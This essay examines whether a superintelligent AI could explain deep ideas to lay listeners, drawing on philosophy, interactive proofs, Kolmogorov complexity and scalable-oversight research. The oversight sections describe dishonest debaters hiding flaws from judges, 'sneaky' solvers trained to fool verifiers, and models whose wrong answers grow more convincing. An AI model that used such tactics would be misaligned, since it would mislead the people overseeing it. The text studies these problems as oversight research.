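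Chomsky argues that physics has been in roughly this position since Newton. Galileo and his contemporaries counted a theory as intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that push on other parts. Gravity acts across empty space with nothing touching, and Newton himself called that an absurdity. Later physicists got used to it. They stopped asking for a world they could understand and settled for theories they could understand. If Chomsky is right, Newton's law is easy to explain today partly because few listeners still ask how one body can pull on another across nothing. (Einstein later replaced the pull with curved space-time, which is no easier to picture.)

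### Too long to follow or too short to be accurate

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He considers an AI system that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation of a refusal would list all hundred facts and all the weights in the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. The applicant could follow an explanation that named only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also counted, and the decision might have been different based on those two alone.

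He draws two conclusions about advanced AI from cases like this. The first, *unexplainability*, is that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, *incomprehensibility*, is that for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

One step in Yampolskiy's argument is a mathematical proof. He compares a perfect short explanation to a compressed file from which a computer can restore the original exactly. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string. So no method can give each of the eight its own shorter version. The same is true at every length, which means that some strings can't be shortened without losing information.

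*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a related theorem, that any explanation simpler than the shortest complete description of an AI model must get some of the model's outputs wrong. This is hard to dispute, because an explanation that got every output right would itself be a complete description of the model.

But neither result shows that any particular decision is unexplainable. The counting argument shows that some strings are incompressible, and the decisions people care about may not be among them. Both results also rely on a very strict standard of explanation. Suppose the mortgage system refuses everyone whose debts are more than ten times their income, regardless of the other facts. Then "We refused you because your debts are twelve times your income" is short, clear and completely accurate. It leaves out 98 facts and doesn't explain how the system treats people with smaller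 debts, but the applicant asked only about their own refusal.

One of Yampolskiy's own examples counts against him in the same way. A superintelligent chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A good player could then see why the move was right without knowing anything about how the program found it. People who ask about a deep idea usually want to know why it is true, but the theorems about compression are about describing everything a machine does.

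The other steps in his argument are analogies, and the most ambitious one uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He acknowledges that the matching need not preserve what the decisions were about. Gödel's theorem also limits everyone who uses the same axioms, including a superintelligent system, so it can't by itself show that one party understands something the other can't.

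He also compares people to a machine with a small fixed memory, which can't tell whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match up, and a superintelligent system to a slightly more powerful machine that can. But he concedes that with infinite time people and the system would in theory belong to the same class. So the comparison adds little to the fact that people are slow and forget things.

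Yampolskiy's last analogy is with intelligence tests. He predicts that people will fail to understand any concept that needs an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and nobody knows how to find the score that a concept requires.

Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. That is too strong, since Galileo's reasoning about inertia is both. But for some decisions, the explainer does seem to have to give up either accuracy or clarity. A system could avoid the problem by choosing only actions it can explain. Yampolskiy advises against this because the system would sometimes have to pass over the best action.

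### An idea that doesn't come apart

The argument about indivisible ideas applies even if humans can grasp every concept involved. People can hold only a little in mind at once, so they learn anything long in pieces. That works when each piece makes sense together with a short summary of the others. It would fail for an idea whose 100,000 pages make sense only together, the kind raised earlier as an objection to Deutsch. If a useful idea were like that and had no shorter version, no human could learn it, however good the teacher.

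An idea that could not be explained to a lay listener would have to be useful and long, have no shorter version, and resist summary. Most of the long things that people know can be summarized. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, runs to more than 10,000 pages, but it consists of theorems, and a mathematician can use a theorem after forgetting its proof. A million random digits almost certainly have no much shorter version, but they divide into completely independent pieces and contain nothing to understand.

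It is easier to find a fact that can't be broken into simpler parts than an idea that can't. Suppose a thousand equations in the same thousand unknowns, with each unknown multiplied by some arbitrary number, together make the first unknown equal to 7. If you leave out any one equation, the first unknown could be anything, so the complete answer to "Why 7?" is all thousand equations. A lay listener could learn how to solve such equations in an afternoon by practising on two equations with two unknowns, but she would never have a reason for the 7 that she could keep in her head. The 7 isn't a deep idea, though, because she can't learn anything from it about other cases.

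Nobody has produced an indivisible idea that is also useful in new cases. Parts of computer-generated chess endgame tables may come close, and so may large neural networks, which contain billions of numbers that mean very little individually. But researchers have found parts of these networks that they can study separately, and the rest may be many small ideas rather than one big one.

The lack of a known example is weaker evidence against indivisible ideas than it seems. A human reader who came across one would see only 100,000 confusing pages, and could not tell whether the idea was indivisible or just badly written. To show that it had no shorter version, they would have to rule out every shorter text.

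### Never, or not in an afternoon

If McGinn is right about consciousness, or if indivisible ideas exist, then there are some things no human can ever understand. But a superintelligent system could not always explain deep ideas to a lay listener if even one of them takes years to learn, however well it is taught. This would be true even if every graduate student in the subject understood that idea perfectly.

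Most of the replies to McGinn rely on time or on other people, and a lay listener has little of either, so the replies are more encouraging for humanity as a whole than for that listener. Boudry and colleagues doubt that human understanding will ever reach a hard limit. They expect progress to get slower and slower without quite stopping. They say that experts in relativity can develop an intuitive feel for it after years of exposure. In quantum mechanics, a beginner can do little more than trust the mathematics, while an expert can often sense that an answer is wrong. Some understanding is also spread across many people, and probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson.

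Dennett asked for an example of a creature that can understand a question but not its answer. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from is one for at least a few years. She knows what she is asking but can't follow an explanation that involves DNA, so her parents tell her about a seed and an egg. McGinn mentions in passing that children are often in this position. The example doesn't support his argument that some answers are permanently beyond human understanding, because children grow up. But it does apply to lay listeners, who by definition won't spend years learning enough to understand the answer.

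An adult who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 115,000 words in eight hours, the length of a fairly long book, and far fewer if the material is hard. If the shortest faithful explanation of an idea for an untrained reader is longer than that, no explainer can fit it into eight hours, however well it knows the reader. The Feit–Thompson theorem looks like such a case. The reader would first have to learn what a group is and what "solvable" means, and then follow an argument that took 255 pages even when written for specialists.

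A superintelligent system might find a much shorter proof. People have found shorter routes to old results before, so the length of the known proof doesn't show that a short one is impossible. But the system could always explain a deep idea simply only if every deep idea had such a route, including those that only a superintelligent system could discover.

### Who has to prove it

These philosophers argue largely over who has the burden of proof. Chomsky treats limits as normal for any organism, so he expects anyone who exempts humans to give a reason. Dennett thinks language is that reason, and that it shifts the burden to those who say humans have such limits. Boudry and colleagues go further and ask defenders of each alleged mystery to show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, could bring us any closer to a solution. They add that McGinn would need to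 know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that we can't understand it.

That seems a fair demand of someone who predicts that humans will never solve a particular problem, but it asks too much of Chomsky, who claims only that there are limits somewhere. Past experience doesn't settle the matter either. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's essays in the London Review of Books, Fodor observes that pessimists can point to a long history of failure, and optimists to problems that looked hopeless until somebody had a good idea.

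When the listener is a layperson, those who say a superintelligent system could always explain a deep idea have more to prove than those who doubt it. "Always" covers every deep idea, including those nobody has thought of, so they are making a claim about cases they can't examine. Boudry and colleagues find the same fault in McGinn. Feynman explained his prizewinning work to a general audience in *QED*, but that is only one case. A doubter needs only one counterexample, but it must be an idea that has no short and faithful explanation, not just one that nobody has managed to explain. For most ideas, there is no known way to prove that no such explanation exists. Mathematicians can sometimes do so for a theorem, by proving that every proof of it from a given set of axioms is too long for anyone to read.

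## The view that a listener needs only to check, not to understand

A person may be able to find out that a theorem is true even if every proof of it is too long for anyone to read. People who hold the third view think that finding this out is usually enough. They can grant that a superintelligent system would have ideas it couldn't explain to a lay listener. But they argue that the listener only needs a way to catch the system when it is wrong, which can be far easier than understanding the idea. The engineers who put an uncorrected clock into orbit in 1977 tested relativity in this way, and the test would have worked just as well if none of them had known the theory.

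The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this view as the title of a talk, *Proving Without Explaining, and Verifying Without Understanding*. He considers the computer science behind the view some of the easiest in his field to explain to the public.

### Two balls and a colour-blind verifier

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof* in 1985. It is a conversation between a prover, who may be enormously powerful but whom nobody has reason to trust, and a verifier, who is weak but can ask questions, make random choices and carry out simple checks. The rules must have two properties. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules will convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability. Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity*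 (2007) opens its chapter on interactive proofs with a quotation that sets out the same requirements for any method of proving theorems: it should be possible to "prove" a true theorem and impossible to "prove" a false one.

The usual example needs no mathematics. Peggy has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. Victor is colour-blind and can't tell them apart, so he suspects that there is no difference. He shows Peggy one ball in each hand, then puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin, which she can't see, to decide whether to swap the balls. He shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

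If the balls are different colours, Peggy looks at them and answers correctly every time, so the test is complete. If they are the same colour, she can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right each time. A cheat therefore passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty, so the test is sound for any practical purpose.

Victor can run this test without knowing anything about colour, but Peggy must not be able to tell whether he has swapped the balls. If she can see behind his back, or has noticed that he always swaps on the odd rounds, she can pass with two identical balls.

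After twenty rounds, Victor is almost certain that Peggy can tell the balls apart, but he still has no idea what colour is or which ball is red. *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell*, a handout from Columbia University, presents the example as a way for Peggy to prove that she knows which ball is red and which is green, but swapping the balls can't show that. Someone who had learned the two colour words the wrong way round, or had noticed a scratch on one of the balls, would also pass. A verifier who doesn't understand the subject can easily check a narrower claim than he thinks he is checking.

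### Proofs that give nothing away

Interaction lets a weak verifier check much more than he could by reading. In computer science, NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a written proof that a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, many harder problems, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof would have to deal with every possible reply to every move, and nobody knows how to make such proofs short in general.

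Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed a technique that Adi Shamir then used to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check through an interactive proof. The technique turns a claim, such as that the first player in a certain game has a winning strategy, into one about polynomials, such as 3x² + 2x + 1, which the verifier tests at random numbers. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the verifier will almost certainly catch a false claim. The verifier can then be nearly sure that the first player has a winning strategy, but has learned nothing useful about how to play.

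In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The two balls are one example. Manuel Blum devised another, in which Peggy claims to know a round trip that visits every town on a large map exactly once. Such a trip can be extremely hard to find. She secretly redraws the map with the towns renamed at random, covers everything with slips of paper, and lets Victor toss a coin. If it lands heads, she uncovers the whole map and shows which new name stands for which town, and he checks that the map is genuine. If it lands tails, she uncovers only the roads of her trip, and he checks that they form a single loop through all the towns. A cheat can prepare a genuine map or a fake loop, but not both, so she fails at least half the time. Because Peggy renames the towns at random each round, Victor never learns her trip on the real map.

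This protocol also applies to mathematical proofs. Given a theorem and a maximum length, a computer can draw a map that has such a round trip only if the theorem has a formal proof within that length. If the digital equivalent of the paper slips is secure, a superintelligent system could therefore let someone check that a proof exists without showing them any of it or helping them understand why the theorem is true.

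But a person convinced this way can't easily convince anyone else. Someone who only hears about Victor's test has to take his word for it, and even a film of his twenty rounds would prove nothing, since he and Peggy could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. Cryptographers have versions that do convince third parties, but checking them requires a computer.

### Two AIs in front of a judge

All of these protocols need a claim in an exact form, but people would mostly ask a superintelligent system questions in ordinary language. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for such questions. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system does better by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends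 on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would include beaches, prices, the weather in February, and every reply to every point about them. The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument. If both sides argue as well as possible, how that line ends is evidence about the arguments left out.

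Another of their examples, counting primes, shows how little the judge needs to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many of them are below 50. If she gives the true number, 15, she is committed to 11 between 50 and 99, where there are only 10, and Bob points to that half. She must then split that half in the same way. After about seven splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 91 by 7. Numbers up to a billion would take about thirty splits. The judge has to add, subtract and test one number, but never has to count the primes. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and a fast, error-free judge, debates like this can settle every problem in PSPACE.

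Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human judges make mistakes. They described a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference, which may still be full of unfamiliar words. For example, the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge can see that this follows without knowing what any of the terms mean. But Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people can do this reliably, and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical and isn't. They also worried that judges might favour what they already believed, and that some arguments depend on concepts that nobody can apply mechanically.

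"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a small program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The result supports debate as a method, but it is little evidence of how well human judges would do.

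### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people in 2020. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the questions as mostly simple but counterintuitive ones about physics. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could locate the mistake. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could only tell the judge that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct, and in both cases almost any step the judge looks at will be fine.

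*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the product of two enormous primes to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that such a number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number. Nobody can do that efficiently, which is why a widely used type of encryption is secure. So Bob will probably challenge a range that contains no factor and lose. The proof that debate can settle everything in PSPACE avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

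The solution is for Bob to estimate probabilities. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but instead of having to find the false one, Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and she gains only to the extent that it was wrong. The debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

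Suppose Alice has made ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. She gains almost nothing, so she can no longer win by hiding a flaw from both herself and Bob.

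But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument that depends on every one of its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. If 400 of 600 studies are favourable, at least 100 of those, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the argument is 4-stable. For a thousand-step proof in which every step has to hold, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1 percent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail. This happens if exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them. The method therefore suits medical or legal evidence much better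 than long chains of mathematics, where many deep ideas are found.

The paper's history is a small example of the difficulty. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### How well people judge

The best-known experiment on debate with human judges tested people who lacked information rather than concepts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The language models arguing for the answers had access to the story, but the judges did not. Each debate lasted three rounds and had at most 900 words in total. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

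Human judges who saw only a question about a story and two possible answers were right 60 percent of the time. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, they were right 78 percent of the time. With two AIs debating, they were right 88 percent of the time. People who have the story score about 89 percent or better, so the debates were nearly as useful as reading it.

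Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. A superintelligent system explaining an idea to a lay listener would be a lone adviser unless someone arranged an opponent. Other evidence also suggests that persuasive skill is dangerous without an opponent. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a language model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing.

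These judges had some advantages that a lay listener to a deep idea would lack. They understood the questions and were missing only the facts, which a genuine quotation could often supply. A textbook quotation would not settle an argument about functors for someone who doesn't know what a functor is. The format also seems to matter. In a 2022 study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which allowed only two turns and limited the judges' time, debates between people over the same collection of stories did not help judges. Michael and colleagues found that judges could discern the truth when the debates were longer and the judge could ask questions.

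### Training a solver to be easy to check

Debate needs two systems and a patient judge. Another approach is to train one system to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a language model only to get the right answers. Its answers stayed correct, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

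They then trained two models in alternation, a solver and a small verifier. The verifier, which in their main runs had about a thousandth of the solver's computing power, learned to predict whether a solution was right. They told the solver to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. After each round they retrained the verifier on the latest solutions, both helpful and sneaky.

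The tricks became subtler. An early sneaky solution to a problem about a lemonade stall rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one set out its working neatly but treated November as having 11 days.

To test whether training against the small verifier made solutions easier for people to check, the researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions as right or wrong. They had 45 seconds for each, with no calculator or scratch paper, and made 15,983 judgements in total. When the solver had trained only for correctness, people became slower and less accurate. When it had trained against the small verifier, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training, which was surprising because no person had taken part in that training. In a smaller pilot test, which had design flaws, people also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions.

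The checkable solver was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 60 percent for the checkable solver and 80 percent for the other. If the same happened with a superintelligent system, people would have to choose between its best answers and answers they could check.

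Kim and Lee tried to avoid the choice by dividing the work. They trained one model to solve the problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the same answers. The rewriting barely reduced accuracy on the test problems, from 57.0 percent to 56.9 percent. Their version of the older method was right on only 22.3 percent, though they acknowledge that this may be partly because its solver couldn't work through a problem before writing out the solution. They also used small, old models and didn't test the results on people.

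A more basic limitation of the translator as an explainer is that it doesn't have to keep the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee call it faithful if its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. It could therefore replace a strange but correct line of reasoning with a conventional one that leads to the same number. A verifier would have no reason to reject the replacement, but a listener would get a false account of how the system found the answer.

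Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction. They count a solution as legible if a reader can tell whether it is right, however the model arrived at it, and they suggest that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. Their test doesn't show how far this extends to lay listeners, because the people in it were short of time but knew all the arithmetic they needed. When the researchers made the verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solver produced gibberish. They suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings. A lay listener might well be too weak to check a superintelligent system's explanations.

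### A verifier who makes mistakes

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their example, a language model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She picks a condition at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with her own records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim fails. If the condition is met, she picks another, and she accepts the schedule after enough passes.

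Only passed checks count, however persuasive the model is. Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule in response to earlier experiments with a single adviser, in which people often chose wrongly because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

The number of checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose a false claim. If only one of the 100 items on the list is wrong, a random check finds it 1 percent of the time. The organiser would need 299 checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent or less, so she would do better to go through the whole list once. But if a false claim would fail half of the checks, as with the coloured balls, five are enough.

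One claim of this easier kind is that a large table of numbers is the matrix product of two others. The verifier can check this without redoing the multiplication. She multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the second table and then the first, multiplies the same column by the claimed answer, and compares the results. A wrong answer passes at most half the time. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how to rewrite any formal proof so that a computer can check it by reading only a handful of randomly chosen symbols, with a false proof failing at least half the time. The rewriting spreads every error through the whole text and makes the proof useless as an explanation.

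Human error makes everything harder. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let c be the lowest probability that the person executes a check correctly. Then a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

If q is 0.5 and the person gets nine checks in ten right, a false claim has up to a 0.55 chance of passing each check, and six checks are now needed to meet the same 5 percent limit. But each check can also reject a true claim by mistake. Even if the system answers every question properly, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Adding more checks would reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

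Small checks can still be better than one big one, because people make fewer mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues prove that under some conditions a series of small checks meets both targets when a single large check, with the same total effort, does not. But they have not measured how often real people make mistakes. In their simulations, a second language model checked answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. They also discuss earlier experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

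### Who can check, and what they miss

A lay listener can verify a claim when she understands it, when she can do each check herself, and when a false claim would fail a good share of the checks. Some results that nobody could have found without a machine meet these conditions. If a system gives the factors of a 600-digit number, anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them. Other claims offer a lay listener nothing she can check in an afternoon. For example, the first testable prediction of a new theory of why a drug works may concern patients twenty years from now.

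People most easily overlook the condition that the listener must understand the claim. Victor knew what it would mean for two balls to be different. Someone who has never studied algebra could flawlessly complete a series of checks on the theorem that every finite group of odd order is solvable, and she would know that a sentence was true without knowing what it meant. She could have a computer do the checking in a language such as Lean, but she would still need an expert to tell her whether the formal statement matched the theorem.

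People often rely on things they don't understand, such as satellite navigation and antibiotics, and mostly come to no harm. But somebody does understand these things, and can work out what to do when they stop working. If only a superintelligent system understood an idea, nobody else could do this. Checking would still protect people against false answers to the questions they had asked, but they would have to go back to the system for every new case, and might not recognise that a case was new, as with the space station's clock.

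Some researchers who work on debate want the judge to understand the answer as well as reach a correct verdict. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who has studied debate at Anthropic, describes the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, the process will end with a human who "fully understood why that answer is correct". But debates are short because they leave out most of the argument. The judge in the holiday example learns how long a passport takes but hears nothing about the beaches. To understand the whole case, a judge would have to hear many more branches of the argument, and a deep idea may have far too many.

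The conference organiser has a similar problem on a smaller scale. She can check that the schedule has no conflicts, but she can't learn from those checks why the system put the keynote in the small hall or which sessions she could safely move. If a pipe bursts in that hall on the first morning, she will have to ask the system for another schedule and check that one too.

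## Whether a short explanation always exists

Checking would matter less if every deep idea had a short explanation that a good enough explainer could find. Whether one always exists is partly a mathematical question, because computer scientists have an exact measure of how short a description of something can be. That measure gives limited support to both sides of the dispute.

### The shortest program

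The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The object must be a string of ones and zeros, which can represent a text, a picture or a formal proof. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A string recording a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who each arrived at it in the 1960s.

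Most strings have no short program, and the argument Yampolskiy used for strings of three digits can also be used to calculate how few do. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits. A program that saves at least 10 bits on one of them has at most 90 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁰ = 2⁹¹ − 1 such programs. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than 2⁹¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or 1 in 512, have a program that saves at least 10 bits. In general, fewer than 1 in 2^(c−1) strings of a given length have a program that saves at least c bits.

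Most strings picked at random have no short program, but this doesn't settle the matter in the sceptics' favour, because ideas are not like random strings. A string with no short program has no pattern, so it contains nothing to explain. The ideas that people want explained are interesting because they have a pattern.

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) recounts how Kolmogorov later looked for a way to separate the pattern in an object from its accidental details. Its example is a coin that lands on one side twice as often as the other and is tossed 1,000 times. A description of the result can first give the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then specify which of the many sequences with that number of heads came up, which takes about 910 bits. The number of heads contains everything there is to understand about the coin, and an explainer can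 leave out the rest because it is luck.

So only the length of the pattern matters to a listener, and the pattern may be a tiny part of the whole, but it isn't always. Mathematicians have proved that some strings are nearly all pattern, and these are the closest thing in this theory to the indivisible idea. But they are very peculiar, and nobody is likely to come across one by accident.

No general method can find the shortest program for every string, even with unlimited intelligence. Suppose a program could work out any string's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A second program could then use the first to go through all strings in order and print the first string whose complexity is over a billion bits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. So the first program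 can't exist. Bédard traces the argument to an old puzzle about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen syllables.

Chaitin went further and proved that for any reliable system of axioms, there is a length beyond which the system can't prove that any particular string needs a longer program. Sceptics would therefore struggle to prove that an idea has no short description. The result doesn't help optimists much either, because a superintelligent system that had shortened an account as far as it could would usually be unable to tell whether a shorter one existed.

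### What the listener already knows

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Bédard gives the standard theorem that changing the language changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. He adds that this amount may be large but becomes irrelevant for strings that are long enough. It matters for a lay listener, though, because if the two languages are a physicist's and the public's, the translation program would have to contain something like everything taught in a physics degree.

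A better measure for explanations is *conditional complexity*, written C(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. If x is the idea and y is what the listener knows, this length depends on the listener.

For example, a mathematician who has forgotten why there are infinitely many prime numbers needs only the hint "multiply them all and add one." She can fill in the rest. If the list of primes ended, the product of all of them plus one would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. But every whole number above 1 is divisible by some prime, so the list must have missed one. Someone who has never heard of primes needs to learn what they are, and why every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, before he can use the hint. That might take ten minutes, after which he understands the same proof she does.

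The theory has a rule for adding up these costs. Apart from a small error term,

C(x, y) = C(y) + C(x|y),

so describing the background and the idea together takes about as much as describing the background, and then the idea to someone who has the background. If the idea depends on everything in a four-year degree, the novice has to get through both. But the novice doesn't need the background for its own sake. C(x), the length of the idea for someone who starts with nothing, can't be much greater than the sum and may be far smaller. The mathematician knows a great deal of number theory that the proof about primes never uses, and a good explainer skips all of it.

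How much background an explainer can skip varies from idea to idea, and people who have that background are poor judges of it. They learned the subject in the order it was taught and may never have needed to find out which parts a particular result depends on. A superintelligent system could presumably work this out for each result and each listener. That would shorten many explanations, but not those of results that depend on most of what a degree in the subject covers.

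### Short to state, long to work out

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which makes it a strange measure of explanations. A program can go through all possible texts in order of length and print the first valid proof of a given theorem. It contains only the axioms, the rules of proof and the statement of the theorem, so it fits on a few pages. Every theorem with a short statement therefore has a proof with low Kolmogorov complexity, even if the proof would take a lifetime to read. Nobody would accept the program as an explanation, and for most interesting theorems it would never finish in practice.

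Kolmogorov mentioned this gap in 1965. Semenov and colleagues quote his remark that some objects have very short programs but take an unrealistically long computation to recover from them. They also give an example that Leonard Adleman published in 1979. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to work out. A random number of the same size probably has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" is a short description of a third number, but finding that number from it takes a lot of work.

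The physicist Charles Bennett named this gap *logical depth* in the 1970s and published a formal definition in 1988. An object's logical depth is the time a standard computer needs to generate it from the shortest possible program, or one nearly as short. Bennett allowed for programs a few bits longer than the shortest because otherwise a trivial change in an object could change its depth enormously. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) compares Kolmogorov complexity to the size of a compressed file and logical depth to the time it takes to unpack the file.

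A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program more or less contains the list and only has to copy it out. The second million digits of pi look as random as the coin tosses, but a short program will produce them if it runs long enough. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, says they may be deep, though nobody has proved that no short program can produce them quickly. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) uses a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which did not exist at the time, as its example of a text that is harder to construct than a random one.

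Conditional complexity roughly measures how much prior knowledge someone needs to reach a deep idea, and logical depth roughly measures how much reasoning they need. In a passage quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett argued that the value of a message lies in the things its receiver "could in principle have figured out without being told", but only with considerable effort. That describes well what people hope to get from an explainer.

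People also call an idea deep because it makes many other things easier to work out. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object *wise* if it is deep and having it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow. Newton's law of gravitation fits this fairly well, because it took a very long time to find, and afterwards astronomers needed only months to calculate when a comet would return.

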